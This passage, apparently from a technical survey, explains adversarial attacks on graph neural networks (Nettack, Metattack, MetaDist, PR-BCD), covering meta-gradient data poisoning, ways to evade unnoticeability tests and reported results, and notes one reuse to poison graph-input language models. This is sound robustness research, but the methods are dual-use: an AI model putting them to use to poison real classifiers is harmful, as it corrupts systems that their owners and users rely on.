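Nettack may add word i if this probability is more than half the highest value possible for that paper. Suppose a paper contains only "bayesian", which occurs with 10 other words, and "approach", which occurs with 1,000. The highest possible probability is 0.0505, so the threshold is about 0.025. A new word that has occurred with "bayesian" but not "approach" scores 0.05 and passes. If it has occurred only with "approach", it scores 0.0005 and fails, because sharing a paper with a very common word is weak evidence that the new word belongs.

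Without the condition, the words that Nettack added to papers on neural networks included "david", which appeared in none of the original papers in that class. With it, the added words included "probabilistic", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which appeared at least 25 times. These words look natural in a paper on neural networks, but they also suggest another of Cora's topics, probabilistic models.

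Neither condition measures homophily. The first depends only on the number of links each node has, and the second only on the words within a single paper, so neither distinguishes a false link to a paper on the same topic from one to an equally well-connected paper on another topic. Yet in the one-edge experiment by Zhu and colleagues, every effective change that Nettack made on Cora, PubMed and Citeseer reduced homophily. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposed preserving the distribution of homophily as a supplementary condition, but noted that this is harder to check step by step than the degree distribution.

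The degree test is also easy to evade and insensitive to small changes. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined it and three similar tests, using a global attack on Cora. They generated four times as many candidate edges as they needed and kept those that changed each test's statistic least. This reduced the statistics by 64% to 100% and the attack's effect by at most two percentage points. When the edges were chosen to evade the degree test, the attack became slightly stronger. None of the four tests detected the changes at the 5% level until the attack had altered more than 10% of the graph's edges. Nettack's cut-off is much stricter than the 5% level, but a targeted attack also changes far fewer edges; six edges are about 0.1% of Cora's total.

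The attack does leave traces in other statistics. The extended journal version of the Nettack paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, reports recognisable patterns in the changes, and *DeepInsight* reports that these patterns depend on the graph. In a dense network of political blogs, where low-degree nodes are hard to find, Nettack tends to increase the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes.

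### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, Citeseer and Polblogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links and no node features. They labelled 20% of the nodes, used half of these for training and half for validation, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. For each split, they chose 40 targets that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 random ones. The budget was the target's degree plus two, and they retrained the victim from scratch ten times after each attack. Ngo and colleagues argue that this selection of targets may contain too few high-degree nodes.

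Two simpler direct attacks served as baselines. One followed the gradient, and the other added edges from the target to random nodes of other classes. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
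| Random edges, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The first row is below 1 because the targets only had to be classified correctly by the surrogate, not by the GCN. There is some doubt about which graph the first column describes. The paper lists 2,810 nodes for Cora-ML, but the slides by Zügner and colleagues report the same results for a graph with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, the size of the largest connected component of the ordinary Cora.

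The fall from 0.90 to 0.01 shows that the surrogate was good enough, because changes chosen against a linear model with fixed weights also misled a nonlinear model trained on the altered graph. On the surrogate, about three changes to edges and features were enough to flip the prediction for a typical target, and edge changes had a stronger effect than feature changes.

On the citation networks, the gradient attack came within five percentage points of Nettack despite its errors, because the budget was large enough to allow several poor choices. On Polblogs it trailed Nettack by 35 points and did worse than random edges.

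A budget of the target's degree plus two lets false links outnumber real ones. Random edges still left 61% of the Cora targets correctly classified. One likely reason is that random false neighbours belong to several topics, so they do not all push the prediction towards the same wrong class. Nettack can instead concentrate on whichever class is easiest to reach.

The budget grew with the target's degree, so a high degree gave little protection. After the attack, 0.3% of the targets with one to five links were still classified correctly, as were 5% of those with more than 100. Ngo and colleagues found in 2026 that Nettack, when limited to one change per target, misled a retrained GCN on 33.5% of its Cora targets.

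### Other victims and partial knowledge

The attacker may not know what kind of model the owner uses, so Zügner and colleagues trained two other models, Column Network and DeepWalk, on the graphs that Nettack had altered. Column Network is another GNN. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from random walks through the graph, without using features or labels, and an ordinary classifier then predicts the classes from these representations. On Cora-ML, the share of correctly classified targets fell from 0.84 to 0.17 for Column Network and from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk.

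The attacks transferred less reliably on Polblogs. Column Network still classified 47% of the targets correctly after a direct attack. With DeepWalk, the influencer attack raised the share of targets classified correctly from 63% to 91%.

*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) compares Nettack with a new attack designed against collective classification, an older family of methods that give labelled nodes a score and spread it along the edges. Nettack was stronger against a GCN, but the new attack was stronger against DeepWalk and similar methods, and much stronger against collective classification. False edges chosen for one model can therefore harm others, but they work best on models that resemble the surrogate.

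Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack when the attacker could see only part of the Cora graph. They trained the surrogate on that part, copied Nettack's changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. A direct attack still lowered the margin substantially when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, although it needed more changes. An influencer attack needed 75% of the graph and a larger budget.

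However, the 10% consisted of the nodes nearest the target, not a random sample. On Cora, these would usually include the entire two-hop neighbourhood, so the attacker knew nearly everything that determined the target's prediction and mainly lacked a wide choice of distant papers to link to. The result applies best to a spammer who can explore the accounts around a target, and is weaker evidence about an attacker who sees scattered fragments of a network.

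### RL-S2V: learning to attack from predictions alone

Nettack needs the graph, the features and some labels to train its surrogate, but it never queries the victim model. In the same year, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, an attack that instead queries the victim model repeatedly and needs only the class that model predicts. RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

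Each action adds or deletes one edge. After the last permitted change, the program receives a reward of 1 if the victim's prediction is wrong and −1 if it is still right. From many attempts, it learns a function that estimates the final reward of each possible action. Comparing all pairs of nodes would be slow, so the program chooses one end of the edge first and then the other. On Cora, this cuts the number of options per change from about 7 million to about 5,400. The function is a GNN, so the program can apply it to targets it has never attacked.

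For node classification, Dai and colleagues limited the attack to deleting one edge within two steps of the target and left the trained GCN unchanged. Their method, RL-S2V, reduced accuracy on 1,000 Cora papers from 81.0% to 71.2%, while random deletion reduced it only to 78.5%. Trying every permitted deletion for each paper gave 70.7%, the lowest accuracy any attack could reach under this rule, so RL-S2V was almost optimal. On 500 further papers, where RL-S2V could not query the GCN, it reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, against a possible minimum of 70.8%.

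A simple gradient attack reached 71.3% on the first set of papers, about the same as RL-S2V. Gradients are evidently good enough to find the best single deletion in a small citation network, where each target has few candidates. But the gradient attack needs full access to the model, so reinforcement learning helped here only by requiring less information.

The drop of ten points is small beside Nettack's results, but Nettack could add edges, had a budget larger than the target's degree, and was tested on selected targets with a retrained model. The restriction to one deletion accounts for much of the difference, since Chen and colleagues later found that a single insertion can change more than five times as many predictions on Cora as a single deletion. Dai and colleagues allowed only one deletion because they worried that, with most papers having few links, deleting two or more could change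 a node's true class, in which case the new prediction would not be a mistake. The same concern applies to Nettack's budget of degree plus two, at least in networks where a node's links help to define its class.

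## Metattack: poisoning the graph before training

Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed while it chooses edges, so it ignores how those edges will affect training. This works for a single target node, because a few false edges can overwhelm its neighbourhood. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy over all test nodes can change far fewer edges per node, but can target the model's weights, which affect every prediction. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first global poisoning attack on node classification, which later papers call Metattack. In October 2026, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* still named it as the meta-learning attack for poisoning. The setting is grey-box, and the attacker does not know the type of the victim model.

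### Differentiating through training

Node v from the earlier example belongs to the first class and has an average of 0.5. Suppose v is the only labelled node and the model has a single weight w. A node's score is w times its average, and a positive score means the first class. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on the loss ½(w·x − 1)², where x is v's average. This step sets w to x, so w is 0.5 on the clean graph. A distant first-class node u, whose average is also 0.5, then gets a score of 0.25.

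Three false edges at v lower x to −0.14, and w falls with it. The score of u is now −0.07, so the model misclassifies u, although nothing in u's neighbourhood has changed. Because w has changed sign, the same happens to every other node whose average keeps its sign.

An attacker who holds w fixed cannot find these edges, because they do not enter u's score and the derivative of that score with respect to them is zero. If the attacker lets w depend on the edge, the derivative is 0.5 × (−0.375) = −0.19, where −0.375 is the slope of v's average from the discussion of Nettack. A derivative taken through the whole training process is called a meta-gradient. Researchers in meta-learning use meta-gradients to tune hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the step size, that training itself does not adjust. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and tune it to make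 the trained model worse.

Let θ stand for the surrogate's weights, α for the step size and L for the loss that the attacker wants to raise. Each step of training computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∂L_train(θₜ, A)/∂θ

After T steps, the meta-gradient for the pair of nodes u and v is

gᵤᵥ = ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ + ∂L/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dAᵤᵥ

and the recursion for its last factor is

dθₜ₊₁/dAᵤᵥ = dθₜ/dAᵤᵥ − α · d/dAᵤᵥ [ ∂L_train(θₜ, A)/∂θ ]

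In the formula for gᵤᵥ, ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ is the direct effect of the edge on predictions with the weights held fixed, and the product after it is the effect through training. The recursion starts at zero because the initial weights do not depend on the graph. The expression in brackets depends on the edge both directly and through θₜ, so a small change in the weights at an early step affects the weights at every later step. In practice, the program stores the weights from every step and works backwards through them, which gives the derivatives for all pairs of nodes at once.

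The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps, starting from new random weights. The surrogate is the same linear two-layer GCN as in Nettack, but with the softmax kept.
2. Compute gᵤᵥ for every pair of nodes.
3. Give each pair the score S(u, v) = gᵤᵥ · (1 − 2Aᵤᵥ).
4. Flip the permitted pair with the highest score, and start again until the budget runs out.

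The factor in step 3 is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. Deleting an edge lowers its entry in A from 1 to 0, so deletion raises the loss only where the slope is negative. Metattack allows a change if it leaves no node without links and passes Nettack's degree test, a restriction that hardly weakened the attack. Because the scores are slopes, they have the errors described earlier for raw gradients. Metattack therefore lacks the exactness of Nettack's scores, but it takes training into account.

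The attacker still has to choose L. They want to cause errors on the test nodes but don't know those nodes' labels. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, assuming that a model that cannot fit its training nodes will do badly elsewhere. This can miss good attacks, because an overfitted model has a low training loss but does badly on test nodes. Meta-Self trains the surrogate on the clean graph, predicts a label for every unlabelled node, and raises the loss on those nodes as if the predictions were true. The surrogate still trains only on the real labels.

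### Cheaper approximations

Changing 5% of the edges in Cora-ML means making 399 changes (798 entries of the adjacency matrix A, which records each edge twice), and each change requires a new training run. The time per change grows with T·N², where T is the number of training steps and N is the number of nodes. Memory grows with N² plus the weights from all T steps. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. In *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the attack took 129 seconds to change 5% of the edges in Citeseer, while random selection took 0.04 seconds. The attack ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv, whose adjacency matrix has about 29 billion entries.

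The simplest way to reduce the computation is to treat the trained weights as constants. This first-order approximation keeps only ∂L/∂Aᵤᵥ and ignores how changing an edge affects the weights during training, so in the example it would give the false edge at v a derivative of zero.

Zügner and Günnemann propose another approximation that keeps some information about training. At every step, it computes the direct effect of each edge on the loss with the current weights, and it adds up the results:

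gᵤᵥ ≈ Σₜ [ λ · ∂L_train(θₜ, A)/∂Aᵤᵥ + (1 − λ) · ∂L_self(θₜ, A)/∂Aᵤᵥ ]

L_self is the loss on the predicted labels, and λ sets the balance between it and the training loss. A-Meta-Train uses λ = 1 and A-Meta-Both uses λ = 0.5. The sum contains no second derivatives, and the program can discard the weights after each step, which saves memory but little time. The sum no longer measures how an edge changes the weights, but it still finds edges that make the training nodes hard to fit, so in the example it would favour the false edge at v.

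### Results with 5% of the edges changed

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes in each graph, attacked five different splits and retrained every victim model ten times. The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified. DICE randomly deletes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. It has an advantage over the other attacks because it uses the true labels of all nodes.

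| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

Meta-Self was the strongest attack on all three graphs. On Cora-ML, it changed 399 edges and caused about 200 more papers to be misclassified. The first-order version had almost no effect, so the effect through training causes nearly all of the damage. The summed approximation came close to Meta-Train on Cora-ML, but no single value of λ worked well everywhere. On PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, an approximate attack raised the error from 13.8% to 16.4%, only about one percentage point more than DICE did.

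The attack works about as well with guessed labels as with true ones. When Zügner and Günnemann supplied the true labels, the error was 25.6% on Polblogs, higher than with Meta-Self, and 21.0% on Cora-ML, which was lower. On Citeseer it was about the same.

On Citeseer, both the GCN and Column Network did worse after the attack than logistic regression, a simple classifier that ignored the links and used only the papers' words.

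The damage depends heavily on how many edges the attack changes. On Cora-ML, changing 1% of the edges with Meta-Self raised the error by only 0.4 points, to 17.0%. Changing 10% raised it to 34.5% with Meta-Self and 37.3% with Meta-Train. Polblogs was more vulnerable, and changing 1% of its edges raised the error from 6.4% to 11.4%.

The attack also harmed models unlike the surrogate, but unevenly. DeepWalk's error rose from 20.3% to 28.1% on Cora-ML and from 5.3% to 59% on Polblogs, where random guessing between the two classes would give 50%. Its error did not rise on Citeseer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reused graphs altered by Metattack to poison LLaGA and GraphPrompter, two language models that take graphs as input.

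The attack was much weaker when the attacker saw only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann gave the attack the labelled nodes and some of their neighbours, 30% of all nodes in total, and allowed changes to 10% of the edges. The GCN's error on Cora-ML rose to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, the attack using the exact meta-gradient raised the error by only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

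### The weight-swap test

A poisoned graph can cause errors by making the model learn bad weights, or by giving a model with good weights bad neighbourhoods at test time. To separate these effects, Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version with 25% of its edges changed, then tested both sets on both graphs.

| Accuracy on | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
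|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Changing the graph while keeping the weights fixed lowered accuracy by two or three points, while changing the weights lowered it by more than thirty. Similarly, in the small example, the model with the clean weight of 0.5 classifies u correctly whether or not v has false edges, and with the poisoned weight of −0.14 it misclassifies u on either graph. An owner who finds and removes the false edges must therefore also retrain the model.

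The test also explains why Metattack is a poor evasion attack on such a graph, since an evasion attacker has to work with clean weights. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as more damaging than evasion in general. Li and colleagues explain that a poisoning attacker can make the same changes around the test nodes as an evasion attacker and leave the training nodes almost clean, so poisoning should be able to do at least about as much harm.

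### What kind of edges, and where

Zügner and Günnemann sorted the changes that Meta-Self made to Cora-ML by type.

| Share of all changes | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Deletions | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About four in five of Metattack's changes were insertions, mostly between classes. DICE only deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, and 86.7% of Metattack's changes followed the same rule. The remaining 13.3% made the graph more homophilous. Under the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, such changes would never help an attacker, but the theorem assumes that the model's weights are fixed.

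DICE only deletes edges within a class and adds edges between classes, yet it did far less damage than Metattack, so the type of edge cannot fully explain Metattack's effect. Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack's inserted edges with ordinary ones by the distance between the nodes they join, the degrees of those nodes and the edge's centrality in the network. They found only a slight tendency to join distant nodes and nodes of low degree, and left the question open.

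Later studies found the pattern by checking which nodes had labels. Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, reported that the changes cluster around the training nodes. Li and colleagues counted them on Cora. With 5% of the edges changed, 238 changes joined a training node to a node outside the training set, 13 joined two training nodes, and only 2 joined two nodes outside the training set, though such pairs make up 81% of the graph. That is about one change for each labelled paper, and the average paper has four links, so a 5% budget overall is closer to 25% around the labelled papers.

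This makes the attack depend on knowing which nodes the owner will train on. Zhan and Pei measured this dependence by training a GCN on the poisoned graph's validation nodes instead of its training nodes. With 20% of Cora's edges changed, the switch raised accuracy from 55.9% to 80.5%. An owner with spare labels can easily do this, and the result suggests that Metattack overstates the danger from an attacker who cannot tell which accounts or papers the owner has labelled. A later comparison supports this, since Zhan and Pei's own attack, which uses no labels, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by less than one point at a budget of 5%.

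### The shift between training and test nodes

Li and colleagues explain the crowding as a way to make the training nodes unrepresentative. They describe each node by the average of its own features and its neighbours' features. On a clean graph, these averages have the same distribution among training and test nodes of a class. The paper defines the distribution shift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, averaged over the classes. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

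Their theorem applies to a homophilous graph with two classes, normally distributed features and k neighbours per node. Suppose the attacker inserts cross-class edges evenly within the training set, and that their number is a share Δ of all edges. If a share t of the nodes has labels, each training node gains

Δ·k/t

unlike neighbours. The smaller the training set, the more each of its nodes changes, and the larger the shift. With k = 4, Δ = 5% and t = 10%, each training node gains two unlike neighbours. If class features are +1 and −1 and h is 0.8, the expected average of a first-class training node falls from 0.68 to 0.20, while that of a test node stays at 0.68. With half of the nodes labelled, the same budget would lower it only to 0.56. Under mild conditions, a further theorem shows that inserting cross-class edges in the training set causes a larger shift than deleting same-class ones.

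Both theorems concern the size of the shift, and the evidence that a larger shift produces more errors is experimental. In one experiment, Li and colleagues made the false edges between training and test nodes one-way. The attack became stronger than the original when information could flow only towards the training nodes, and much weaker when it could flow only towards the test nodes.

Another experiment, on Cora, varied the size of the training set, with 10% of the edges changed. When 10% of the nodes had labels, nearly all changes touched the training set. At 50% they were spread almost evenly, and at 90% they concentrated on the few remaining test nodes. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 71.6% with 10% of nodes labelled, from 87.2% to 83.1% with 50%, and from 93.7% to 79.4% with 90%. PGD, a gradient attack that does not differentiate through training, kept its changes to the training nodes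 in all three cases and had almost no effect when 90% of nodes had labels.

This flexibility comes from the meta-gradient. Li and colleagues ran Meta-Self treating the surrogate's weights as constants in the derivative. This moved most changes to pairs of test nodes and left accuracy at 81.7%. When the weights were trained once on the clean graph and never updated, accuracy was 82.8%. The full meta-gradient lowered accuracy to 71.6%.

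On this account, DICE does worse because it spreads its changes over the whole graph and shifts training and test nodes in the same direction. The location of the changes explains only part of the difference, though. When Zhan and Pei aimed DICE at the training nodes, it improved substantially only at high budgets. Li and colleagues had more success with a simple rule that connects low-degree training nodes to nodes of other classes. On Citeseer, it did about as much damage as Metattack and took 0.06 seconds instead of 129.

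Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, regard the same crowding as a flaw. On Citeseer, 177.5 of Metattack's 182.5 changes (averages over several runs) joined a labelled and an unlabelled node. They traced this to the part of the meta-gradient that passes through training, where the loss covers only labelled nodes, and argued that the attack misses useful edges between unlabelled nodes. Removing that part spread the changes out but made the attack much weaker. Their attack, Metacon, keeps it and adds a loss on the unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training. With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN's accuracy was 75.3% on Cora and 63.9% on Citeseer, against 76.9% and 65.9% under Metattack. Metacon lowered accuracy by at most two points more than Metattack did, which suggests that the crowding weakens Metattack only slightly.

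### MetaDist and better use of the budget

A larger improvement came from changing the loss. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, point out that Meta-Self gives each unlabelled node one definite label even when the surrogate was unsure, and never updates these labels as the graph changes. They also build on earlier work on the GraD attack, which showed that Meta-Self's cross-entropy loss wastes changes on nodes that the surrogate already gets wrong.

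The waste comes from the size of the gradient. If the surrogate gives the correct class a probability q, the cross-entropy gradient at that node has size 2(1 − q). This is 1 for a borderline node with q = 0.5 and rises to 1.98 when q is 0.01, even though the node is already misclassified and further changes gain nothing.

MetaDist, the attack that Peng and Xu propose, compares two surrogates. The "teacher" starts with weights from the clean graph, and the "student" trains on the current poisoned graph. If p and q are the probabilities they give to each class, the attack tries to raise the reverse KL divergence

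Σ q · ln(q/p), summed over the classes

With two classes and a teacher that assigns the correct one a probability of 0.99, the gradient has size 2.30 when the student assigns each class 0.5, and falls to 0.18 when the student assigns the correct class 0.01. The attack therefore uses its budget on nodes whose predictions can still change. After each round, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's gradient, so that its predictions stay meaningful on the altered graph without becoming identical to the student's.

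The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained after each attack, in percent, with 5% of the edges changed.

| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.75 | 75.22 | 69.50 | 67.23 |
| Citeseer | 72.14 | 68.34 | 60.46 | 57.55 |
| Cora-ML | 85.62 | 80.60 | 79.88 | 73.77 |
| Polblogs | 95.24 | 77.59 | 74.40 | 68.06 |

MetaDist did about twice as much damage as Meta-Self on Cora and nearly four times as much on Citeseer. Most of the additional damage came from its loss function. Replacing that loss with an ordinary KL divergence gave an accuracy of 74.95% on Cora, almost the same as under Meta-Self, whereas using a fixed teacher gave 68.37%. GraD had already achieved much of the improvement on the two smaller citation networks.

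MetaDist also carries over to other models better than Meta-Self. On Citeseer, Meta-Self barely affected a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, while MetaDist lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 66.6%. ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph during training, kept 94.3% accuracy on Polblogs under Meta-Self but only 85.6% under MetaDist.

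These comparisons are most reliable within a single paper, because data splits and surrogates differ between papers. For Meta-Self on Cora-ML at 5%, Zügner and Günnemann reported a GCN accuracy of 75.5%, Yoon and colleagues 76.4%, and Peng and Xu 80.6%. Measured from each paper's own clean accuracy, MetaDist lowers accuracy on this graph by about 12 points, compared with about 8 for Metattack in its original paper. Peng and Xu's own comparison shows a wider gap, with losses of 12 and 5 points.

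## Gradient attacks that work on large graphs

A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes where an attacker could change an edge. For ogbn-arxiv, with its 169,343 papers, this gives

169,343 × 169,342 / 2 = 14,338,441,153

pairs. The graph has about 63 times as many papers as Cora but about 3,900 times as many pairs. A gradient attack such as Metattack needs a slope for every pair, so it has to store the full adjacency matrix, zeros included. A GCN by itself needs only a list of the existing edges. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, give the memory for each form.

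| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (papers) | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv (papers) | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| ogbn-products (Amazon products) | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| ogbn-papers100M (papers) | 111,059,956 | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack also has to store gradients and intermediate results, which brings the total memory needed to around 20 GB on PubMed. Geisler and colleagues extrapolate to about 1 TB for ogbn-arxiv. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues still ran out of memory when they tried such an attack on ogbn-arxiv.

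### Treating each flip as a probability

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard attack of this kind in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*. They gave each node pair i a number sᵢ between 0 and 1. During the attack, a missing edge has weight sᵢ and an existing edge has weight 1 − sᵢ. The loss then varies smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can optimize all of them together by projected gradient descent (PGD).

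Each round starts with a gradient step, which moves every sᵢ in the direction that raises the attacker's loss L. The new values usually exceed the budget, so a projection replaces them with the nearest values that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most Δ. Together, the two operations are

sᵢ ← clip( sᵢ + η · ∂L/∂sᵢ − μ )

where η is the step size and clip turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The number μ is the same for all pairs. It is 0 if the values already fit the budget; otherwise the program searches for the μ that makes them add up to exactly Δ. Suppose Δ = 1 and four pairs have the values 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 after the gradient step. With μ = 0.45 they become 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

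At the end, the attacker needs a graph in which each edge is either present or absent, and draws one by flipping each pair with probability sᵢ. In the example, 56% of draws flip only the first pair, 6% flip only the second, and 19% flip neither. The remaining 19% flip both, which exceeds the budget. Xu and colleagues drew 20 graphs and kept the most damaging one within the budget.

With fractional edges, the slope can again be a poor estimate of the effect of changing a whole edge. PGD partly compensates by recomputing the slopes in every round, and it can undo a change that turns out badly. On a GCN with fixed weights and 5% of the edges changed, PGD raised the error from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. A greedy attack reached 25.2% and 34.6%. Meta-Self reached only 22.7% and 31.2%, as expected for an attack that works mainly through training. Xu and colleagues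 also built a version of PGD that retrains the model during the attack. On retrained models, it was slightly stronger than Meta-Self on Cora and slightly weaker on Citeseer.

### Searching one random block at a time

PGD stores 14.3 billion values for ogbn-arxiv, although the final graph differs from the original at no more than Δ pairs. Geisler and colleagues avoid this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small random set of pairs and keeps changing the set:

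1. Draw a block of b random pairs and set their values to 0 (in practice, to a negligible positive number).
2. Take a gradient step and project, as in PGD, but only for the pairs in the block.
3. Keep the pairs with positive values and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are positive, replace the lower half of the block.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and refine the values in the current block.
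5. Draw the final graph.

Most of the selection happens in the projection, where subtracting μ reduces weak candidates to 0 and removes them from the block. Memory use grows with b instead of n². For ogbn-arxiv, Geisler and colleagues used a block of 10 million pairs, 0.07% of the total, and the attack needed 4.3 GB.

The attack replaced pairs in its block for 400 rounds. Even a completely new block in each round would cover at most 4 billion pairs, less than a third of all pairs in the graph, so the attack must rely on finding enough harmful edges rather than the single best set. On Cora-ML, with 5% of the edges changed, a GCN kept 71.3% accuracy under PR-BCD and 72.6% under PGD. This is a mild test because the block held about a quarter of all pairs. On larger graphs, a small block weakened the attack, but more rounds recovered some of the lost strength.

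The same paper proposes a greedy version, GR-BCD. It divides the budget evenly over the rounds, and in each round it draws a block, computes the slopes once and flips the pairs with the highest scores. It needs no step size, and its block can be smaller than the budget, but it rarely reverses a bad flip. This weakness made no difference against a plain GCN on Cora-ML, where both attacks reduced accuracy to about 48% by changing 25% of the edges. But when the victim used the Soft Median, a robust replacement for the average from the same paper, accuracy was 69.2% under GR-BCD and 61.5% under PR-BCD.

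### Why cross-entropy wastes the budget

An attack on one node can use almost any loss that lowers the node's margin. A global attack also has to divide its budget among nodes, and the slope of the loss determines which nodes it targets. As discussed for MetaDist, cross-entropy is steepest at nodes that the model already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues often saw cross-entropy rise during an attack on a large graph while accuracy stayed the same.

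The table shows how fast several losses rise as a node's margin falls, for two classes and a margin computed from raw scores. A higher number means the attack gives more weight to that node.

| Loss | Margin 3 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −0.5 | Margin −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
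| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, first used against image classifiers, ignores misclassified nodes. But it gives all correctly classified nodes the same weight, so an attack may use its budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any predictions. Geisler and colleagues proposed two other losses. Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes, and the tanh margin is the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin.

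They proved that a greedy attack flips the predictions of as many nodes as possible if its loss ignores misclassified nodes and favours correctly classified nodes with small margins. The proof assumes that the attacked neighbourhoods do not overlap and that a node with a larger margin needs more changes. For example, if five nodes need 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 changes, an attacker with a budget of 10 changes flips four of them by starting with the node that needs the fewest, but only two by working in the reverse order.

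Masked cross-entropy meets both conditions for two classes. In a greedy attack that changed 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1%, while ordinary cross-entropy lowered it only to 73.6%. In PGD, however, masked cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 73.6%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary cross-entropy. The projection probably causes this. Once a node is misclassified, the gradient stops strengthening its false edge, but the projection still subtracts μ in every round. The edge weakens until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the node goes back and forth across the decision boundary.

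The tanh margin avoids this because its slope stays steep just past the boundary, so the attack pushes a node well past the boundary before moving on. With this loss, PGD reduced accuracy to 66.2%. The advantage shrinks when the budget is large enough to reach confident nodes too.

### Results on graphs with millions of nodes

The next table gives a GCN's accuracy, in percent, under white-box evasion attacks. PR-BCD uses the tanh margin loss, and GR-BCD uses masked cross-entropy.

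| Graph | No attack | DICE, 5% | GR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7 | 81.7 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 64.5 |
| PubMed | 78.1 | 76.6 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 62.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.6 | 69.0 | 36.1 | 35.1 | 23.5 |
| ogbn-products | 75.1 | 71.7 | 58.6 | 49.5 | 46.5 |

On ogbn-products, the largest graph in the global attacks, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy below 60%, roughly what a neural network that doesn't use the edges achieves. But 2% is about 2.5 million edges, more than most real attackers could change.

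The two largest graphs look much more fragile than the small ones partly because of how the experiment defines the budget. The budget is a share of all edges, but only 29% of the papers in ogbn-arxiv are test papers. A 5% budget allows about 58,000 edge changes for roughly 49,000 test papers, and Geisler and colleagues estimate that each attacked node in ogbn-arxiv effectively gets four times the budget of one in the smaller graphs.

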